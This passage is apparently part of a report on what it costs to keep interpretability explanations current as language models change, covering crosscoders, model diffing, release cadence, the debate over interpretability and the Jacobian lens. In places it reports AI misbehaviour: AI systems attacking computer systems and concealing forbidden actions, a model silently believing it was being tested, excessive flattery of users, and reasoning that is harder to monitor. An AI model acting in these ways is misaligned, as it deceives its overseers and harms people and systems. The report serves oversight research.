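penalty = λ Σ fᵢ (length of dᵢ in the base model + length of dᵢ in the chat model)

Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and λ is 0.4. The penalty lowers each strength by λ/2, here 0.2, but never below zero, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The strength falls to 0.8 in the chat model and to zero in the base model, so the concept looks new in the chat model even though the base model already had it.

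A crosscoder can also split one shared concept into a separate entry for each model. The penalty is the same for two separate entries as for one shared entry, so it does not discourage the split.

Minder and colleagues developed a test of how strongly each feature is really present in the two models. They also changed the training to keep a limited number of the strongest features rather than penalise strength. On the base and chat versions of a 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, this greatly reduced the false reports and revealed more features that really were specific to the chat model, including some related to refusing requests.

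Model diffing compares a new model with an earlier one to find what changed, so its usefulness is limited by how well the earlier model was explained. If the original circuit reproduced 87% of a behaviour, model diffing won't explain the other 13%. The method also works best when the new model was trained starting from the earlier one. If the new model was trained from scratch, researchers first have to work out which of its parts correspond to parts of the earlier model.

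### The upkeep of one explanation for a year

Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort customers' complaints, and has paid $250,000 for an explanation of how the model decides that a complaint is about fraud. Over the next year, the supplier issues five fine-tuned updates and one new base model. These hours are invented:

| Work | Times a year | Hours each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the tests on every new version | 6 | 8 | 48 |
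| Repair the explanation after a fine-tuned update | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Look for the known mechanism in the new base model | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Work out a new mechanism if that search fails | 0.5 on average | 1,000 | 500 |
| **Total** | | | **668** |

At $125 an hour, the expected cost for the year is $83,500, or a third of the cost of the first explanation. The bank would actually pay $21,000 if the known mechanism is still there, or $146,000 if it isn't. The 50% chance of failure comes from the group-composition networks, where one explanation fitted about half. That chance could easily be higher for a new base model with a different design.

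The eight-hour check is possible only if the original team left tests that others can run, so the bank should ask for the code, the prompts, the output measure, the ablation method and the expected results. It should also add recent complaints to the tests, since customers may start writing about new kinds of fraud.

### How quickly models are replaced

The leading model changes much more often than once a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the top-ranked model changed 17 times, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. GPT-4 had held the top position for about a year, and the next-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months.

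If the bank always used the leading model, it would switch to about seven new base models a year. At 588 hours for each, counting the same 50% risk, the upkeep would cost about $546,000 and occupy more than two full-time researchers. Speed would also be a problem, because one person needs half a year to do 1,000 hours of work, and by then the lead would have changed three or four times.

For published studies, the time between a model's announcement and the appearance of an explanation gives a rough idea of the delay:

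| Model | What researchers explained | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Choosing between two names | About 3 years and 8 months |
| Chinchilla | The last stage of answering multiple-choice questions | About 16 months |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Selected prompts, with attribution graphs | About 5 months |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Features halfway through the model | About 11 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Selected activations, described in words | None: the work was part of the audit before release |

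The delays don't show how much work the explanations took. For most of those years, hardly anyone was trying to explain GPT-2, and Anthropic can study its own models before releasing them. But the quickest results also explain the least about the models' mechanisms.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations helped the researchers find cases where the model believed someone was testing it but did not say so. They checked such findings with other methods. The autoencoder also needs upkeep, because both of its language models start as copies of the model under study and need further training.

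Model releases may become less frequent. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. The company also says it has paused the general release of new frontier models (Mathur, 2026, *AI's familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn't for everyone*). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* refers to recent system cards for GPT-6.2, so OpenAI has kept releasing new versions. Six extra weeks would give one researcher about 230 hours, enough to look for a known mechanism but probably not to work out a new one.

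Seven weeks at the top of an index is also much shorter than the time a model stays in use. The bank in the example has little reason to change its complaint sorter just because another model is better at mathematics.

### Can explanation catch up?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He thought a thorough scan of a model's internals might be five to ten years away, but extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He called this a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

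His target was to detect most problems, which requires less than a complete explanation. A doctor can often detect a tumour on a scan without knowing how it started. Even so, the published results look far from that. Anthropic's auditing test with natural language autoencoders had a 12% success rate. This rate does not measure how often problems go unnoticed in ordinary models, but no published result shows that the target is close.

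Neel Nanda, whose work on modular addition is one of the most complete explanations of any network, has given up on complete explanations of large models. He told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that he had once hoped researchers could understand everything important in a model, but had since found too much mess and complexity. In particular, he no longer expects anyone to rule out deception by showing that the unexplained part of a model is too small to contain it.

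Nanda still thinks interpretability can do a lot of good. He recommends simple tools such as probes, partly because a monitor that doubled the cost of running Gemini would double the budget Google needs. He doesn't think interpretability or any other method can guarantee that a model is honest. His position suits a developer who needs several imperfect checks, but it won't satisfy a regulator who requires an explanation of how a model reached a decision.

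Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, goes further. He and Laura Hiscott wrote the AI Frontiers article that called the whole quest misguided. They prefer to start from patterns spread across many neurons and use them to monitor and control behaviour, without explaining every small part. In practice, this is quite close to Nanda's advice, although Nanda wants the field to keep investing in several approaches.

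Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that some questions about a model, such as whether it is scheming or confused, are hard to settle from its behaviour alone and would be much easier to settle if we knew the mechanism. He also expected real understanding to remain useful in future systems, where quick methods might stop working. His evidence of progress includes the small circuits found in sparse models, though these models are still far from commercial scale.

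Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* adds that researchers can observe every activation in a network and repeat any experiment, which biologists cannot do with living things. It estimates that fewer than 150 people worldwide were working on interpretability full time in 2025. On this view, slow progress is weak evidence of what a larger effort with automated tools could achieve. Goodfire sells interpretability work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about access is correct.

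In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to sceptics who claim that faithful explanations must become too complicated to be useful as models grow. He argues that current methods may fail but better ones may exist, though he does not show that this is likely. His answer to the claim that interpretability never improves models is stronger, since the discovery of induction heads, for example, led to better designs for another type of language model.

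The criticism Potts finds hardest to answer concerns safety. In 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI discovered this from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody needed to find a circuit. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large-scale adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for the long term. The audit of Opus 4.6 is the kind of example he was missing, though the account of it comes from Anthropic, which developed the model.

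These disagreements are partly about what standard explanations should meet. Nanda and Amodei want to catch dangerous behaviour, which may be possible with partial knowledge. Gao wants explanations that remain reliable when a model's behaviour gives no clue. Nobody has shown that full explanations of large models are impossible, but the delays above give little reason to expect them while a current model is still in use.

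### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its original programme. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was also studying models at other levels of abstraction.

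Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning happens only in a model's activations, monitors need to read those too.

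The other main reason is the number of real incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey says investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its situation affected the decision. A team can answer these questions about one incident without explaining the rest of the model.

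Anthropic's decision is good evidence that it did not expect the full decomposition programme to meet its needs soon enough. The company had been one of the programme's main supporters, and it can study frontier models more closely than almost anyone else. The decision does not prove that full decomposition cannot work, since Lindsey justifies the change by new and urgent needs.

### The Jacobian lens

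In July, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of the team's newer tools, the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. A lens turns a model's activations into something people can read, usually a ranked list of words. The J-lens lists the words that the activations would tend to make the model say, even if it does not say them in the current text.

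An older method, the *logit lens*, applies the model's final output weights directly to activations from an earlier layer. This can work badly because the layers in between would normally transform those activations first. The J-lens includes an average version of that transformation:

word scores = U × J × x

Here x is the list of activations at one layer and position, and U contains the output weights. J is an average *Jacobian*, a grid of numbers that shows how fast each later activation changes when an activation in x changes slightly. Researchers average these rates over many pieces of text, so the lens reflects an activation's usual effect rather than its effect in one sentence.

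Suppose someone asks a model for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. The model should answer "euro", but it may first have to identify the country. If the J-lens ranks "France" highly at a middle layer, the model is probably using that concept to reach its answer. Researchers can test this by changing the concept inside the model and checking whether the answer changes to match.

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of representations found this way the J-space. In Anthropic's experiments, these representations affected Claude's performance on reasoning tasks, and Claude could use a single representation for several purposes. For example, when "France" was active, it could recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still held normal conversations but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities.

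The experiment also shows that the lens leaves a lot out. According to Anthropic, the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, so explaining these automatic behaviours would still require other methods. Even when the lens works well, its list of words shows which concepts are present, but not how the model found or combined them.

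Averaging can also let one noisy text distort the result. Suppose an activation raises the score of a word at rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 in three texts, but the calculation gives −3.0 in a fourth because of noise. The average is −0.3, so the lens would wrongly show that the activation makes the word less likely. In October, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters and calculates a separate Jacobian for each. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. Ideally, it would drop the fourth text, giving an average of 0.6.

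The J-lens is relatively easy to recalculate for each new version of a model. For a model with 3,500 activations per token, each layer needs a grid of about 12 million numbers, compared with 0.9 billion for a dictionary with 131,000 entries. The results are already words, so nobody has to label them. Hugging Face's *J-Space* shows readers how to try a small example on an open model. *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) describes many other variants and points to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for comparing them.

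Researchers who make a new lens for every model version still need to check each one, especially if they want to compare readings over time. If "deception" appears more often after an update, the model may have changed, or the difference may come from the new lens's average. They should run the old and new lenses on a fixed set of texts and confirm important readings by intervening on the model.

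### What would count as keeping pace

A simple measure is the share of a version's working life during which its users have a current explanation:

covered share = 1 − (time needed to explain the version / time the version stays in use)

If the explanation takes longer than the version stays in use, the covered share is zero. The next table uses the working times assumed earlier, with one researcher:

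| Job | Time needed | Version used for 26 weeks | Version used for 7 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason for one decision, from an attribution graph | 2 working days | 98% | 94% |
| A circuit, if the known mechanism is still there | 2 weeks | 92% | 71% |
| A circuit, if the mechanism is new | 26 weeks | 0% | 0% |

Researchers can already keep pace with changing models if they only have to explain the reasons behind a few important individual decisions. Monitoring requires a tool that is ready when the model goes into use, and the J-lens may meet that requirement for the concepts it can read.

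How hard it is to update a circuit explanation depends mainly on whether the old mechanism survives in the new model. If several people can divide the work, about four researchers could complete 1,000 hours of it in seven weeks, but they would finish just as the next version arrived. Teams would make progress by showing, over several generations of a model, that they can usually find the components that play the known roles in each new version within days.

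No one has produced a full algorithm or a useful guarantee for a commercial language model, so there is not yet one to keep current. For small networks, a guarantee can be easy to renew. Even a slight change to the weights invalidates the old proof, but a computer can repeat the calculation for the new weights, as Wu and colleagues did for 100 separately trained networks. If the new bound is much weaker, the explanation may no longer fit the network.

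The company using the model can also keep each version for longer. In a narrow domain, it can delay an update until the explanation has passed its tests again on the new version. This is easiest when the company holds the model's weights, because a supplier can withdraw a hosted model. The bank could keep its complaint sorter for three years while the leading model changed twenty times, as long as it kept testing the old version on new complaints.
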